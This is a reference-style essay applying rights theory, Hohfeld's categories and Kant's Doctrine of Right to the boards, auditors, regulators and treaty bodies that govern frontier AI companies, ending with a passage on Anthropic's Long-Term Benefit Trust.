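# Rights-based principles as constraints on the institutions that govern frontier AI developers

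## What a rights-based constraint is, and which institutions it applies to

A rights-based constraint is a limit on what a person or an institution may do that comes from what they owe to particular people. It differs from a goal, which can be traded off against other aims. A government trying to reduce deaths from fire may settle for a smaller reduction to save money, but if it owes every suspect a fair trial, it may not skip one because the money would save more lives elsewhere. Philosophers have mostly discussed such limits in connection with the state, and Immanuel Kant argued that people can have secure rights only under common public institutions. The same ideas bear on the institutions that oversee the companies developing powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Those institutions exist largely to keep people safe, and the question is whether they owe anyone something that limits how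 they may do so.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules should apply to the company and not to the model. Developers alter their models almost weekly, and technical thresholds that legislators wrote a few years ago missed a later generation of models that were plainly at the frontier. A theory of rights provides a separate reason to apply rules to the company, because a company can owe a duty and pay damages when it breaks one.

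Four kinds of institution govern frontier AI developers. A board of directors, sometimes alongside a trust that appoints some of its members, controls the company from inside. Private auditors test its models and check its procedures, either under contract or with authority from the state. State regulators and courts can compel it through orders, fines and damages. International bodies, such as treaty organisations and human rights courts, bind states and reach companies mainly through them. Ball defines governing as setting rules for how people use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, resolving disputes about them and holding violators to account. Few institutions do all of this. An auditor can report a breach but usually cannot fine anyone, and a court can decide a dispute only after someone brings it.

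### The parts of a right

A right has a holder, a duty-bearer, a content and a remedy. When a user signs up for an AI service on the promise that nobody will sell her conversations, she is the holder, the developer is the duty-bearer, the content is that the developer does not sell them, and the remedy is whatever a court would order if it did. If the developer sells them anyway, it wrongs her in particular, which gives her a standing to complain that a stranger lacks.

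Many statements of principle about AI leave out some of these parts. "AI should respect human dignity", for example, has some content but no duty-bearer or remedy. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that published sets of AI ethics principles differ so much that companies cannot tell what they must do, and that courts award no remedies for a breach of ethics. A moral right can exist where no court will enforce it, but anyone designing an institution has to decide which body will hear complaints and what that body can order.

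The hardest part of specifying a right is often identifying who has the duty to fulfil it. A right against assault binds everybody, with or without a government. A right to receive something, such as health care, is less clear, because until an institution assigns the work, nobody in particular has failed to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) traces this point to the philosopher Onora O'Neill. A right to protection from dangerous AI models has the same difficulty, because until an institution has the job of testing models, an injured person can say that somebody should have tested this one, but not who. The contrast with assault is limited, since enforcing the right against assault also requires services that cost money, such as police and courts.

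The word "right" covers several things. Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist, distinguished four of them, and most philosophers and lawyers still use his scheme. Each type pairs one party's position with a matching position held by another.

| Type | Meaning | Position of the other party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B owes A a duty | Duty | A user has a claim that the developer keep its promise not to sell her conversations. |
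| Liberty (or privilege) | A has no duty to refrain | No claim | Where no law or contract forbids it, a developer is at liberty to release a new model. |
| Power | A can change the rights or duties of B | Liability | A regulator has a power if it can order a developer to withdraw a model. |
| Immunity | B cannot change the rights or duties of A | Disability | A developer has an immunity against seizure of its models if no official has authority to seize them. |

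The distinctions matter because people switch from one type of right to another within an argument. A developer may say that it has a right to train larger models. If no law forbids the training, the developer has a liberty, which means only that it breaks no duty by going ahead. Having that liberty does not settle whether a legislature may take it away. To show that the legislature may not, the developer would need a separate argument that it has an immunity.

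Familiar rights are usually bundles of all four types. A developer that owns a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) has a liberty to run the model, a claim that others not copy it, a power to license it and some immunity against confiscation. Each of these rights has limits. Owning a model, like owning a computer, does not give anyone a liberty to break into someone else's machine with it. Much of institutional design concerns powers and immunities, which form the upper layer of the bundle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a constitution as a layered structure of rights that distributes authority over rules. The charter of a regulator or an audit body is a smaller structure of the same kind.

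### How much a right can withstand

Hohfeld's scheme specifies to whom someone owes a duty but not how strong that duty is, and theories of rights differ on its strength.

Suppose a regulator could secretly read every conversation that users have with a model, and that doing so would lower the total risk of harm by catching some people who are planning frauds, cyberattacks or worse. This resembles real proposals. Ball, for example, lists usage monitoring, to detect illicit requests, among the safeguards that governance should encourage developers to adopt. The difference is that here the state reads the conversations and the users never find out. If users have a claim against being monitored in this way, may the regulator still go ahead?

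Someone who treats the claim as a side constraint answers no. The term comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* sets out his argument in detail. A person may sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later, since the same person gets both. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, extend this reasoning to society as a whole. Nozick replied that society consists only of separate people, so no single being undergoes both the sacrifice and the benefit, and sacrificing one person for the rest simply uses that person. He also concluded that nobody may violate a right even to prevent more violations of a similar kind, which many readers find odd. On this view, the regulator must refrain from the secret reading even if it would expose a gang about to steal the conversations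 of twice as many people.

Critics call this a paradox, because if such violations are bad, fewer of them should be better. One reply is that wrongs to different people cannot be summed, because no one suffers the total. But the same would then be true of deaths, and there would be no reason to rescue five people rather than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* regards the problem as unsolved. Nozick's argument has another gap. In the monitoring case, the users are themselves members of the public that the reading protects, and each might gain more in safety than she loses in privacy. If so, nobody has sacrificed her for others. Nozick saw that an argument against sacrifice does not by itself rule out interference that benefits the person interfered with. Anyone who objects to the reading in this case has to argue that the right protects her choice about who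 reads her words, whether or not she chooses well.

Even Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when violating them would prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The chapter *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his discussion slips from "to some extent" to "entirely". That seems right at least in the monitoring case, where the separateness of persons is a good reason to resist some trades of privacy for safety but isn't enough to rule out all of them.

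On the threshold view, a right holds against ordinary gains but gives way when enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a threshold constraint as a ban on a kind of act that applies only up to a certain point. In a standard example, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. Similarly, the regulator may not secretly read what people typed to catch petty fraud, but might be allowed to do so to stop an attack that would kill thousands. Some versions set the threshold at one level of disaster for every right. Others set a higher threshold for graver wrongs, so reading people's login times would have a lower threshold than reading what they typed.

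A third position treats privacy as an interest to be weighed against others, with no special protection. To compare the positions, let *B* be the expected harm the reading prevents and *C* the total intrusion on users, assuming one scale can measure both.

- Weighing: the regulator may read if *B* > *C*.
- Fixed threshold: it may read only if *B* > *T*, where *T* is some large amount that stays the same whichever right is at stake.
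- Sliding threshold: it may read only if *B* > *kC*, where *k* is well above 1. (This is the simplest form.)
- Side constraint: no value of *B* is enough.

The sliding version looks a good deal like weighing with a heavier weight on one side, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an argument that it gives the same verdicts as a suitably weighted consequentialism. It is also hard to justify placing the threshold at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Regulators have a further difficulty because they deal in chances, whereas in the stock examples the bomb will certainly go off. If an attack would kill a million people and the reading removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of it, the expected saving is ten lives. A threshold view gives a regulator very little guidance if it doesn't specify whether to compare the million or the ten with a threshold of a thousand.

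Human rights law also involves weighing, but in a more structured way than comparing *B* with *C*. According to Chatham House, when the UN Human Rights Committee considers the right of peaceful assembly, it first asks whether a state has interfered with the right, then whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to an aim the treaty permits. The European Court of Human Rights has developed its own tests for the bulk interception of online communications. A regulator that secretly read everything without statutory authority could fail the lawfulness test before anyone had estimated the benefit.

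Even when a regulator is justified in reading users' conversations, it may still owe them something. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a person can permissibly "infringe" a right, as opposed to violating it, but still has obligations afterwards. A starving man who justifiably eats a stranger's pie should still apologise, and pay for it if he can. By the same reasoning, a regulator that justifiably reads people's conversations owes them at least an account of what it did. It cannot give that account while the programme stays secret, so the secrecy needs its own justification, which may cease to apply long before the justification for reading does.

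A lawyer drafting the rules might try to avoid these conflicts by writing the exceptions into the right, so that users would have a right that nobody read their conversations *except for safety purposes*. Thomson and Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of law, objected to defining any right this way. They argued that nobody could list all the exceptions, and that a right that already contains them can't help decide whether a given exception is fair.

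### Three relations

The discussion so far has covered only the regulator and the users. Arguments about AI governance involve at least three relationships, and people often fail to distinguish them.

Developers have obligations to the public, including people who have never used an AI model but whom someone might harm with one. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, although states remain the main bearers of duties. Governing institutions also have obligations to the public. A regulator must not itself wrong people, as it might by reading their conversations, and it may also have to protect them from developers. Governing institutions have obligations to developers too, such as giving them a hearing before imposing a penalty. Lawyers and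 philosophers regularly describe corporations as having rights, though whether a company has them in the way a person does is open to dispute.

A principle can constrain any of these relations, and its requirements can conflict. Suppose a test suggests that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The regulator's duty to the public is a reason to suspend the model that afternoon, but its duty to the developer is a reason to hear the company's answer first. Or suppose an auditor finds a security flaw. People at risk have some claim to know about it, but the developer has a claim to the auditor's confidentiality, and publication might help attackers. Saying that "rights" favour one side in such cases is of little use without specifying whose rights they are and against whom.

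Consent can also prevent a wrong to one party without preventing a wrong to another. If the developer willingly hands the conversations over, the regulator has not wronged the developer. It may still have wronged the users, because in Hohfeld's terms the claim to privacy is theirs, and the developer has no power to waive it unless they granted that power. Ball proposes a bargain with a similar structure. Developers would opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return would be protected from tort liability (the liability to pay for harm done to others) when customers misuse their models. The government and the developer agree to this, but a person whom a customer later injures does not, and she loses her remedy against the developer. Better oversight might well leave her safer on the whole. Whether that justifies removing her remedy depends on which view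 of rights one holds.

### The consequence-based alternative

Under a purely consequence-based approach, designers would first choose the arrangement of boards, auditors, regulators and treaties expected to produce the best results, then give people whatever rights help to produce them. Those rights would be rules that do good when people generally follow them. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought of rights this way. He held that a right is something society ought to protect because of the benefit of doing so.

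A consequentialist might well support a legal ban on the secret reading programme, arguing that officials overrate the benefits of their own programmes, that somebody will eventually leak the archive, and that users who learn of the reading will move to models that nobody monitors. But if good evidence showed these claims to be false, the consequentialist would no longer have a reason to support the ban.

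Its defenders count this as an advantage. They can explain why a right exists and why it has particular exceptions, while those who ground rights directly in the status of persons have trouble explaining either. Jeremy Bentham, Mill's predecessor, dismissed natural rights as "so much flat assertion", and Thomas Nagel, who defends a status-based view, concedes that the value behind it is extremely difficult to explain. The defenders can also readily justify overriding a right to prevent a catastrophe, which matters because much of the case for regulating frontier AI rests on catastrophic risks. And they can compare institutions by their records and replace a failing auditing scheme without first settling what anyone is owed.

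The usual objection is that rights of this sort are too weak. It is not obvious, for example, why the best set of rules would forbid framing an innocent man to prevent a riot. Some consequentialists meet part of the objection by giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, so that a large total gain no longer justifies every loss to an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that predictions about which rights produce which results are so imprecise that a theorist can usually reach the rights she wanted at the start. This seems more serious for AI, because estimates of the harm that a future model might do are less precise than most, and the officials and companies who make them often have a stake in the answer.

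## Kant's account of equal freedom and why it requires public institutions

In *The Science of Right* (1797), Kant asked what people may force one another to do and who may do the forcing. Scholars usually call the work the Doctrine of Right because it is the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. It is narrower in scope than his better-known *Groundwork*, which presents the categorical imperative as the supreme rule for everything people deliberately do.

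Scholars disagree about whether Kant's theory of right derives from the categorical imperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek hold that it does not, while Paul Guyer defends the connection. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025) argues for the connection by elimination. Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reason, morality and prudent self-interest, and if rights rested on self-interest, people could disregard them whenever that served their interests. Right must therefore be the part of morality that others may enforce. The dispute has limited bearing on the design of institutions, because both sides accept that duties of right are enforceable.

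### Outward freedom

Under Kant's universal principle of right, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a law that applies to all. Right covers only people's outward dealings with each other. It protects their choices but not their wishes, so someone who unkindly refuses a favour has not violated anyone's rights. It also does not depend on their purposes, so a sale is judged by whether both parties agreed freely, regardless of whether the buyer profits.

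Freedom in this sense is independence from another person's choice. Kant calls it innate right, the only right people have by birth; they have to acquire all others, such as property. *Kantian-Republicanism* (Elijah, 2025) illustrates it with a car whose engine a neighbour can turn off remotely whenever he chooses. Even if he never does, the owner can drive only where he lets her. The example is part of Elijah's account of Arthur Ripstein, whose *Force and Freedom* (2009) is now the standard reading of Kant's political theory.

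Innate right includes innate equality, which means that nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. It also includes a presumption that a person has wronged no one until he does something wrong, and the freedom to tell others what he thinks. Kant separated these elements so that someone who denies an obligation in a dispute can appeal to them. *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers, 2024) argues that innate right helps settle who carries the burden of proof in court but seldom allows judges to strike down legislation.

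Kant argues that enforcement is compatible with a right to independence, despite the apparent conflict. A wrong is a hindrance to freedom, so force that stops the wrong is "a hindering of a hindrance". For example, a creditor with a right to repayment can have the debtor forced to pay, rather than only appeal to his conscience, and this is consistent with the freedom of everyone, including the debtor.

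Virtue, unlike right, depends on a person's motives and on the ends he adopts. Force can make a debtor pay, but it cannot make him pay out of respect for his duty. A developer that keeps users' conversations private only because it fears a fine has done everything it owes them as a matter of right. A regulator may require the developer to encrypt the conversations and report leaks, but it may not require the staff to care about privacy.

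Ava Thomas Wright's *Rightful Machines* (2022) applies this distinction to autonomous machines. She argues that designers should first make machines follow duties of right, which everyone could accept, because people disagree about what virtue requires in particular cases. She asks which duties a machine should follow. Institutions raise the further question of who has the authority to settle such duties for everyone, and who decides whether a company has breached them. Kant's argument for the state is an answer to that question.

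### Why well-meaning people still need institutions

Kant thinks that people would need a state even if everyone meant well, because each would do "what seems good and right in his own eyes". Elijah explains that Ripstein finds three separate defects in a condition without a state: unilateral judgment, unsettled rights and a lack of assurance.

Unilateral judgment is a defect because of innate equality. When I declare that a field is mine, I claim to impose a new duty on everyone else to keep off it. I can't impose that duty on my equals just by declaring it. Kant says that even if everyone else ordered a man off his land, their combined will would still be one-sided. Only a will that includes him too can bind them all. So if every frontier AI developer agreed on how much testing a new model needs, their agreement would have no more authority over the public than one company's decision.

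The content of rights is also unsettled, even for people who reason carefully. Kant imagines that he is caught in a shower, goes into a house and borrows a cloak, which someone then steals from him. He and the owner never discussed who would bear such a loss. By private reasoning, he thinks, it falls on the borrower, since nobody supposes that the owner lent the cloak and also insured it for free. A court would place the loss on the owner, because a judge cannot rely on guesses about what they intended and can be certain only of who owns the cloak. The same problem arises when someone buys a horse at a public market and later learns that it was stolen. Both the buyer and the original owner have good arguments. A court lets a buyer who followed the market's rules keep the horse, and leaves the owner a claim against the seller.

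AI models can raise the same kind of question. If a customer retrains a model on its own data and the altered model injures a stranger, honest people may disagree about whether the developer or the customer should pay. Kant's theory does not settle the question, which leads to an old complaint against him. G. W. F. Hegel, a German philosopher of the next generation, objected that Kant's moral imperative was only a principle of non-contradiction. Hegel was criticising Kant's ethics, but his complaint extends naturally to the principle of right, which forbids people to interfere with what is mine without specifying what that is. Laura Valentini, a contemporary political philosopher, makes a similar objection. According to Elijah, she argues that Kant cannot base justice on freedom if people must know what justice entitles each person to before they can identify a violation of freedom.

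Ripstein replies that what Valentini calls circularity is really indeterminacy, and that this is why people need institutions to make and apply rules. The reply works as an argument for having a legislature and courts. But it helps a legislator much less in choosing a rule, and there Valentini's objection still holds, because making the developer pay and making the customer pay could both be consistent with equal freedom.

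The third defect is a lack of assurance. Kant holds that nobody has to respect other people's possessions unless they guarantee to respect his, and that he may demand this guarantee before anyone has robbed him. A developer that delays a release for three months of safety tests is in a similar position if it has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. Good intentions help somewhat with this defect if each developer can tell that the others have them, but they do not give anyone authority over others or settle who should pay for an injury.

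If legitimacy required complete assurance, however, no state could be legitimate. The philosopher Niko Kolodny raised this difficulty, which others call the guarantee problem. On Ripstein's reading, people are free only if nobody is able to use what is theirs without permission, and no police force can ensure that. Elijah proposes that a state's legitimacy should depend only on whether it solves the problem of unilateral judgment. This repair seems reasonable, because otherwise the first developer to evade an AI regulator would show that the regulator had never had any authority. Even under Elijah's proposal, though, a regulator that could hardly enforce anything would leave careful developers without the assurance they need.

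Kant concludes from these defects that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to enter a common legal order, and that they may compel others to enter it with them. He calls this the postulate of public right. Until they enter one, people hold property and similar rights only provisionally, in the expectation that public law will confirm them.

Not every Kantian gives the state this central place. *External Freedom and Kantian Legal Philosophy* (2025) argues that the universal principle of right can support demands made in the name of all before any institution exists. One of its examples is the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which the court looked to the relation between a manufacturer of ginger beer and the woman his product had harmed, although no earlier legal decision had established a duty between them. If that is right, a developer could have a duty of care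 towards a stranger before any legislature enacts one. But even if the manufacturer's duty existed before the judgment, he and the injured woman still needed a court to determine that it did.

### Three powers, exercised in the name of all

Kant's remedy for these defects is a state with three powers, which he compares to the steps of an argument. The legislature lays down a general law, the executive applies it through commands, and a court reaches a verdict in each case. For example, a legislature might ban the release of any model that gives amateurs real help in making a pathogen. An agency would then order a developer to withdraw a particular model, and if the developer disputed the order, a court would decide whether the model fell under the ban.

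Kant holds that different people must hold the legislative, executive and judicial powers. He calls a government despotic if it both makes and executes the law, since it could then justify any order by changing the law. The legislature may reform or depose the executive but may not punish it, because punishment is an executive act. Neither may judge cases, because either could wrong the person whose case it was deciding. Kant wanted citizens to judge one another through representatives, as on a jury. Many modern regulators write detailed rules, investigate breaches and impose the first penalty themselves, so they fit this scheme only if a legislature defines their task and a court can overrule them.

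Formal separation may not be enough. Kant observed that members of a parliament who want posts in the army, the navy or the civil service for themselves and their families will do what the minister wants. An auditor who hopes a developer will renew its contract has a similar reason to be lenient. Somebody also always holds power that no one above them can check. For this reason, *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* argues that no mechanism can guarantee justice unless officials choose to act justly.

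A legislature escapes the problem of unilateral judgment only if it represents everyone. People can't wrong themselves through their own decisions, so a law that everyone makes for everyone wrongs nobody. Actual unanimity isn't achievable in a large country, so in his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant accepts majority votes by elected delegates, provided everyone has agreed to the principle of majority rule.

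Kant nevertheless excluded most people from voting. These "passive citizens" included all women, servants, apprentices and anyone else who depended on another person for a living. A wig-maker could vote because he sold a product, but a barber could not because he sold only his labour. Kant admitted that the line was "somewhat difficult" to draw. He insisted that passive citizens keep their freedom and their equality before the law, and that the law must allow them to work their way up to active citizenship. But he also made being an adult male a condition of voting, so it is hard to see how a woman could become an active citizen.

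Kant's exclusion of passive citizens from voting does not follow from his premises. Innate right belongs to everyone, and laws bind people without wronging them because those people share in making them. A modern Kantian can therefore reject passive citizenship and keep the rest of the theory. The theory still has difficulty with people who are affected by a decision but share no legislature with those who make it, as when a company in one country releases a model that people use in another.

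The ban on resistance is harder to remove, because it comes from the same reasoning as the case for the state. If the people may use force against their ruler whenever they think he has broken the constitution, Kant argues, they are judges in their own cause. If some other body may decide the dispute and enforce its decision, that body is the real supreme power, and the same question arises about it. Kant therefore allows subjects to complain, publish criticism and press for reform, and allows their parliament to refuse what the executive demands, but he forbids rebellion, even against abuse that the people find unbearable. Capps and Rivers point out that an absolute duty to obey seems to contradict the categorical imperative.

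Ripstein replies that the ban protects a state only if it maintains at least a minimal condition of law, so it did not protect Nazi Germany. This answers the objection for the worst regimes, but not for a state that keeps its courts and parliament while persecuting a minority. It also leaves open who decides that a state has fallen below the minimum, which is the difficulty Kant began with. Elijah abandons Kant's position and holds that a state has authority only while its people keep some control over it. The objection is therefore serious for Kant's theory of the state, but it matters less for disputes between a developer and a regulator, because the regulator is not the supreme power. The developer can challenge an order in court and criticise it in public, and Kant's argument rules out only defying or evading it.

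### Possible consent and publicity

Kant offers two tests of whether a law or policy is just. The first is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. According to Kant, they could not agree to a law that made one class hereditary rulers, or to a war tax that burdened some landowners and exempted others of the same class. But a proportionate war tax on everyone would pass, even if it was oppressive and most taxpayers thought the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. A law that permanently fixed a church's doctrines would fail because it would prevent later generations from correcting mistakes.

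A statute that made today's AI safety tests permanent would have a fault similar to the one in the church example if it prevented people from replacing the tests when they learned more. But possible consent is usually an undemanding standard. Kant says that if people could conceivably agree to a law, they must regard it as just, even if they would probably vote against it today. The standard therefore rules out privilege and unequal burdens but allows a great deal of bad policy. Both a strict licensing regime for developers and a lax one might pass it, provided that each treated similar companies alike.

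The second check is publicity. Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat it. One of his examples is a state that promises aid to an ally but intends to break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If it announced this intention, no other state would ally with it. A developer would fail the same test if it published a safety policy stating which safeguards it will use for which risks, while privately planning to drop the safeguards as soon as a competitor got ahead.

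An unjust policy can pass the test, because someone with overwhelming power can announce it and still carry it out. The developer's exception would pass if the developer openly wrote it into its policy and customers had nowhere else to go.

Publicity allows some secrecy. A statute may openly permit the police to conduct secret searches under certain conditions. Kant allowed the police to search private houses only in cases of necessity and with a higher authority's approval for each search. He also allowed the state to make a secret society disclose its constitution when public safety required it. By analogy, a regulator could require a developer to hand over its internal safety procedures, but a regulator that secretly read all users' conversations without a published law authorizing it would fail the publicity test.

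### Five tests for a governing institution

These premises yield five tests to apply to a board, an auditor, a regulator or a treaty body. Kant did not list these tests himself; they are this reference's own derivation.

| Test | Premise in Kant | What an institution needs in order to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authorisation | Nobody may bind others by unilateral judgment. | Its powers come from a law made in the name of everyone it binds. |
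| Reciprocity | Nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. | Its rules apply on equal terms, with no exemption for those who write them. |
| Independent adjudication | Nobody may be judge in his own cause. | Someone with no stake in the outcome decides disputes about its rules and orders. |
| Enforceability | Rights carry an authority to compel, and people need assurance that others will comply. | Someone can make an unwilling party comply. |
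| Publicity | A policy that its authors could not announce without defeating it is unjust. | It publishes the principles on which it acts. |

The arrangement of institutions as a whole should pass every test, but a single institution need not pass them all alone. For example, an auditor that cannot impose fines may still belong to an arrangement in which a regulator acts on its reports.

Reciprocity is harder to establish here because developers can't give orders to the regulator that governs them. Kant exempted the head of state from reciprocal coercion, arguing that whoever could coerce the supreme power would be supreme instead. That argument does not apply to a regulator, because its officials are subject to the same laws as everyone else and a developer can ask a court to make the regulator obey those laws.

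The five tests assess the bodies that make, apply and enforce a law, so an institution could pass all five and still administer a foolish one. Possible consent is not on the list because it applies to the law's content.

### A wise developer that decides alone

Suppose a developer has a new model that could speed up the search for medicines but also help someone build a biological weapon. Its directors consult experts and decide that a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable. They find that the model is just within this limit and release it. Suppose also that they have chosen wisely, and that a well-informed legislature would have set the same limit.

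The decision still fails at least four of the five tests. Company law authorises the directors to run a business, but that alone does not authorise them to decide what danger the public must accept. There is no reciprocity, because members of the public cannot set terms for the developer. If ten developers each claimed the same authority and released a model at the limit, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which nobody had chosen. The directors are also judges in their own cause, because the company earns money from the release. Nobody outside the company can enforce the limit, so the directors could relax it next month. The decision may pass the publicity test if the directors publish the limit and their reasons.

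Kant discusses a similar case in politics, that of a ruler who governs his subjects benevolently, as a father governs his children. He calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", since even when the results are good, the subjects depend on the ruler's judgment about what is good for them and on his kindness in wanting it. People at risk from the developer's model similarly depend on the developer's directors continuing to be wise and careful.

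The developer could reply that everyone exposes other people to some risk, as drivers do on every journey without asking permission. But drivers are bound by speed limits and licensing rules that a public authority has made for everyone, and they do not decide for themselves how dangerous driving may be. The Kantian complaint is that the developer does decide for itself how much risk to impose on others, and this complaint would apply even if a legislature could properly allow the risk. Whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them in itself is a separate question.

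The developer could also reply that no law forbids the release. This argument is stronger if a legislature has deliberately chosen to let developers set their own limits. A law to that effect could well pass the test of possible consent, and it would supply the missing authorisation, but the directors would still be judging their own case unless someone could challenge their decision. If the legislature has never considered the matter, the absence of a law shows only that it has made no decision.

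A consequentialist can raise the more troublesome objection that a public authority might set a worse limit than the developer did, and more people might die as a result. Kant accepts that a legislature can misjudge what is prudent without wronging anybody, so a careless regulator could pass all five tests while a wise developer fails most of them. The Kantian can answer that people who suffer from a bad public rule can criticise it, vote against those who made it and challenge its application in court, whereas correcting a private decision depends on the directors. This answer is good when there is time to correct the mistake but weak when a single mistake is catastrophic, and Kant's premises do not supply a better one.

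A developer can still set a limit for itself before a legislature acts. By analogy with property before there is a state, that limit can have provisional standing if the developer treats it as a substitute for a public rule and is prepared to give it up when one arrives. The limit loses that standing if the developer uses it to argue against having a public rule, because on Kant's account people who want a common rule may compel those who refuse to accept one.

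## The developer as a corporation with powers granted by law

Directors who release a risky model on a company's behalf rarely pay for the resulting harm with their own money. People injured by the model can sue the company, but once its assets run out, they bear the rest of the loss while the shareholders keep their other property. This is hard to reconcile with Kant's principle of innate equality. Kant wrote about trading companies only in passing, but the contemporary philosopher Garrath Williams has extended his theory to corporations and concludes that they need a public justification and public safeguards.

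### Why companies depend on public law

Williams begins with what people can do using only private rights such as property and contract. Two merchants can buy a ship together and agree to share the profits. The ship belongs to the merchants, because a partnership is only a relationship between them and cannot own anything. If one merchant fails to pay his personal debts, a court may force the sale of the ship. The merchants can ask lenders to agree in advance not to claim the ship, but they cannot make such an agreement with a stranger whom one of them later injures.

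A corporation solves this problem by owning the ship in its own name. It has its own debts, and it continues when members die or leave. Members cannot create this arrangement by contract, because it changes the rights of people who never signed the contract. Creating it requires an act of public authority, such as the charter that Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company in 1600, or a general law under which anyone can register a company.

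The people who act for a corporation also gain legal powers without the liability that an individual would bear. When merchants founded the Dutch East India Company in 1602, the leading ones signed its loans and had to repay them if its funds ran short. Later, company officials signed instead, and only the company owed the money. Williams calls this scandalous from a Kantian point of view, because the merchants still directed the company but no longer answered for its debts. The French revolutionaries applied the same principle of equality radically, abolishing guilds, religious estates and many other corporations.

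Williams does not go that far. Some work that a free society needs, such as a university's, has to outlast the people who do it and stay independent of the government. People should also be able to run a charity without risking their homes. But they may not limit their own liability. A legislature has to set the limits for everyone, and it can justify this privilege only by a purpose the public could accept. Williams concludes that a corporation may never be merely a tool for the private ends of those who control it.

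General registration laws restore equality between business rivals, but not between a company and a person it has injured and cannot compensate. Kant accepts that some people own far more than others because everyone has the same right to acquire property. Similarly, anyone can now register a company for a small fee, but having that option does not compensate the injured person. Williams concedes that negligent staff may be liable alongside the company, and that it is often reasonable for the company to pay. His argument is therefore strongest for harms larger than the company's assets, which are the harms that people fear most from frontier AI.

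Williams argues that a corporation needs a defined purpose, procedures for choosing and removing the people who act for it, and an outside body that can inspect and reform it. The purpose should be neither too rigid nor so broad that insiders can use it for whatever they like. Kant saw a badly designed, overly rigid corporation at his own university, where a professor named Kypke left money for student housing. Kypke required nightly checks on the residents and a generous salary for the supervisor, but left no means of revising these terms after his death. One example of an outside body is Britain's Charity Commission, which reviews charities' annual reports, investigates suspected misconduct and can reject a change of purpose. Williams adds that directors of large organisations often do not know what their departments are doing, so they need reliable ways to find out. He also holds that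 the state may oversee a corporation but may not appoint its officers or dictate its daily decisions.

Williams has serious reservations about the usual business corporation, with its shareholders, directors and employees. Kant offers one argument in its favour, that a state may promote prosperity to keep itself secure. But if a company exists to enrich its shareholders, it looks very much like a tool for private ends. In *Kant Corporations and Political Change*, Williams adds that employment gives a company rights over people, which is often deeply problematic unless workers have their own organisations, such as unions. A defender of shareholder control could say that profit-seeking companies together make a country richer, so no single company needs a public purpose. That defence seems adequate for a bakery but less convincing for a company whose ordinary business could cause a catastrophe,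 because greater prosperity does not by itself justify exposing everyone to one.

### What a company's own rights rest on

Lawyers call companies "artificial persons", but this does little to establish which rights they have. On the orthodox view, which Kurki (2023) describes in *Legal Personhood*, a legal person is anything that holds or can hold legal rights or duties. On Kant's account, only human beings have innate right. A company's rights, such as those of property and contract, are acquired, and it has them because the law allows it to exist. In Hohfeld's terms, the legislature keeps a power to change those rights unless another law gives the company an immunity.

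The law may therefore impose conditions on a company that it could not impose on a person. Kant held that a private individual who lies does no legal wrong unless the lie takes something from somebody, as fraud does. Williams argues that corporations whose purpose is to gather and share knowledge, such as news organisations, are not free to lie in this way. By similar reasoning, a legislature could require a developer to disclose every failed safety test, open its records to inspectors and insure against harm to strangers. Kant even thought the state could dissolve a corporation once the public reason for it had ended, provided it compensated the living people who lost by its dissolution.

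On the opposing view, a company is a group of people who keep their rights when they join it. The United States Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), holding that protecting a family company's religious exercise protects the people who own and control the company. If that is right, the state cannot make members give up their rights as a condition of incorporation, just as it cannot make drivers give up free speech to get a licence.

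In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation exists "only in contemplation of law". Yet the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite the college's charter, because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted, and Delaware, where many large American companies register, reserves this power. A right that the law confers can therefore be secure, unless the legislature has reserved the power to change it.

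The members' view correctly holds that individuals in a corporation keep their own rights, such as a founder's freedom of speech and an employee's privacy at home. But it cannot explain limited liability towards strangers, because no group of individuals had that privilege to contribute. Conditions on the privilege are easiest to defend when they relate to the reason for granting it. Compulsory insurance meets that standard because the owners do not otherwise pay for the worst harms, but a duty to praise the government does not. People who dislike the conditions could in theory trade as partners with full personal liability. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from strangers does not have that option. It therefore depends heavily on the legal privilege, and the state could abuse its control over that privilege.

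### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent trust of five people who have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust could elect four of seven directors when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

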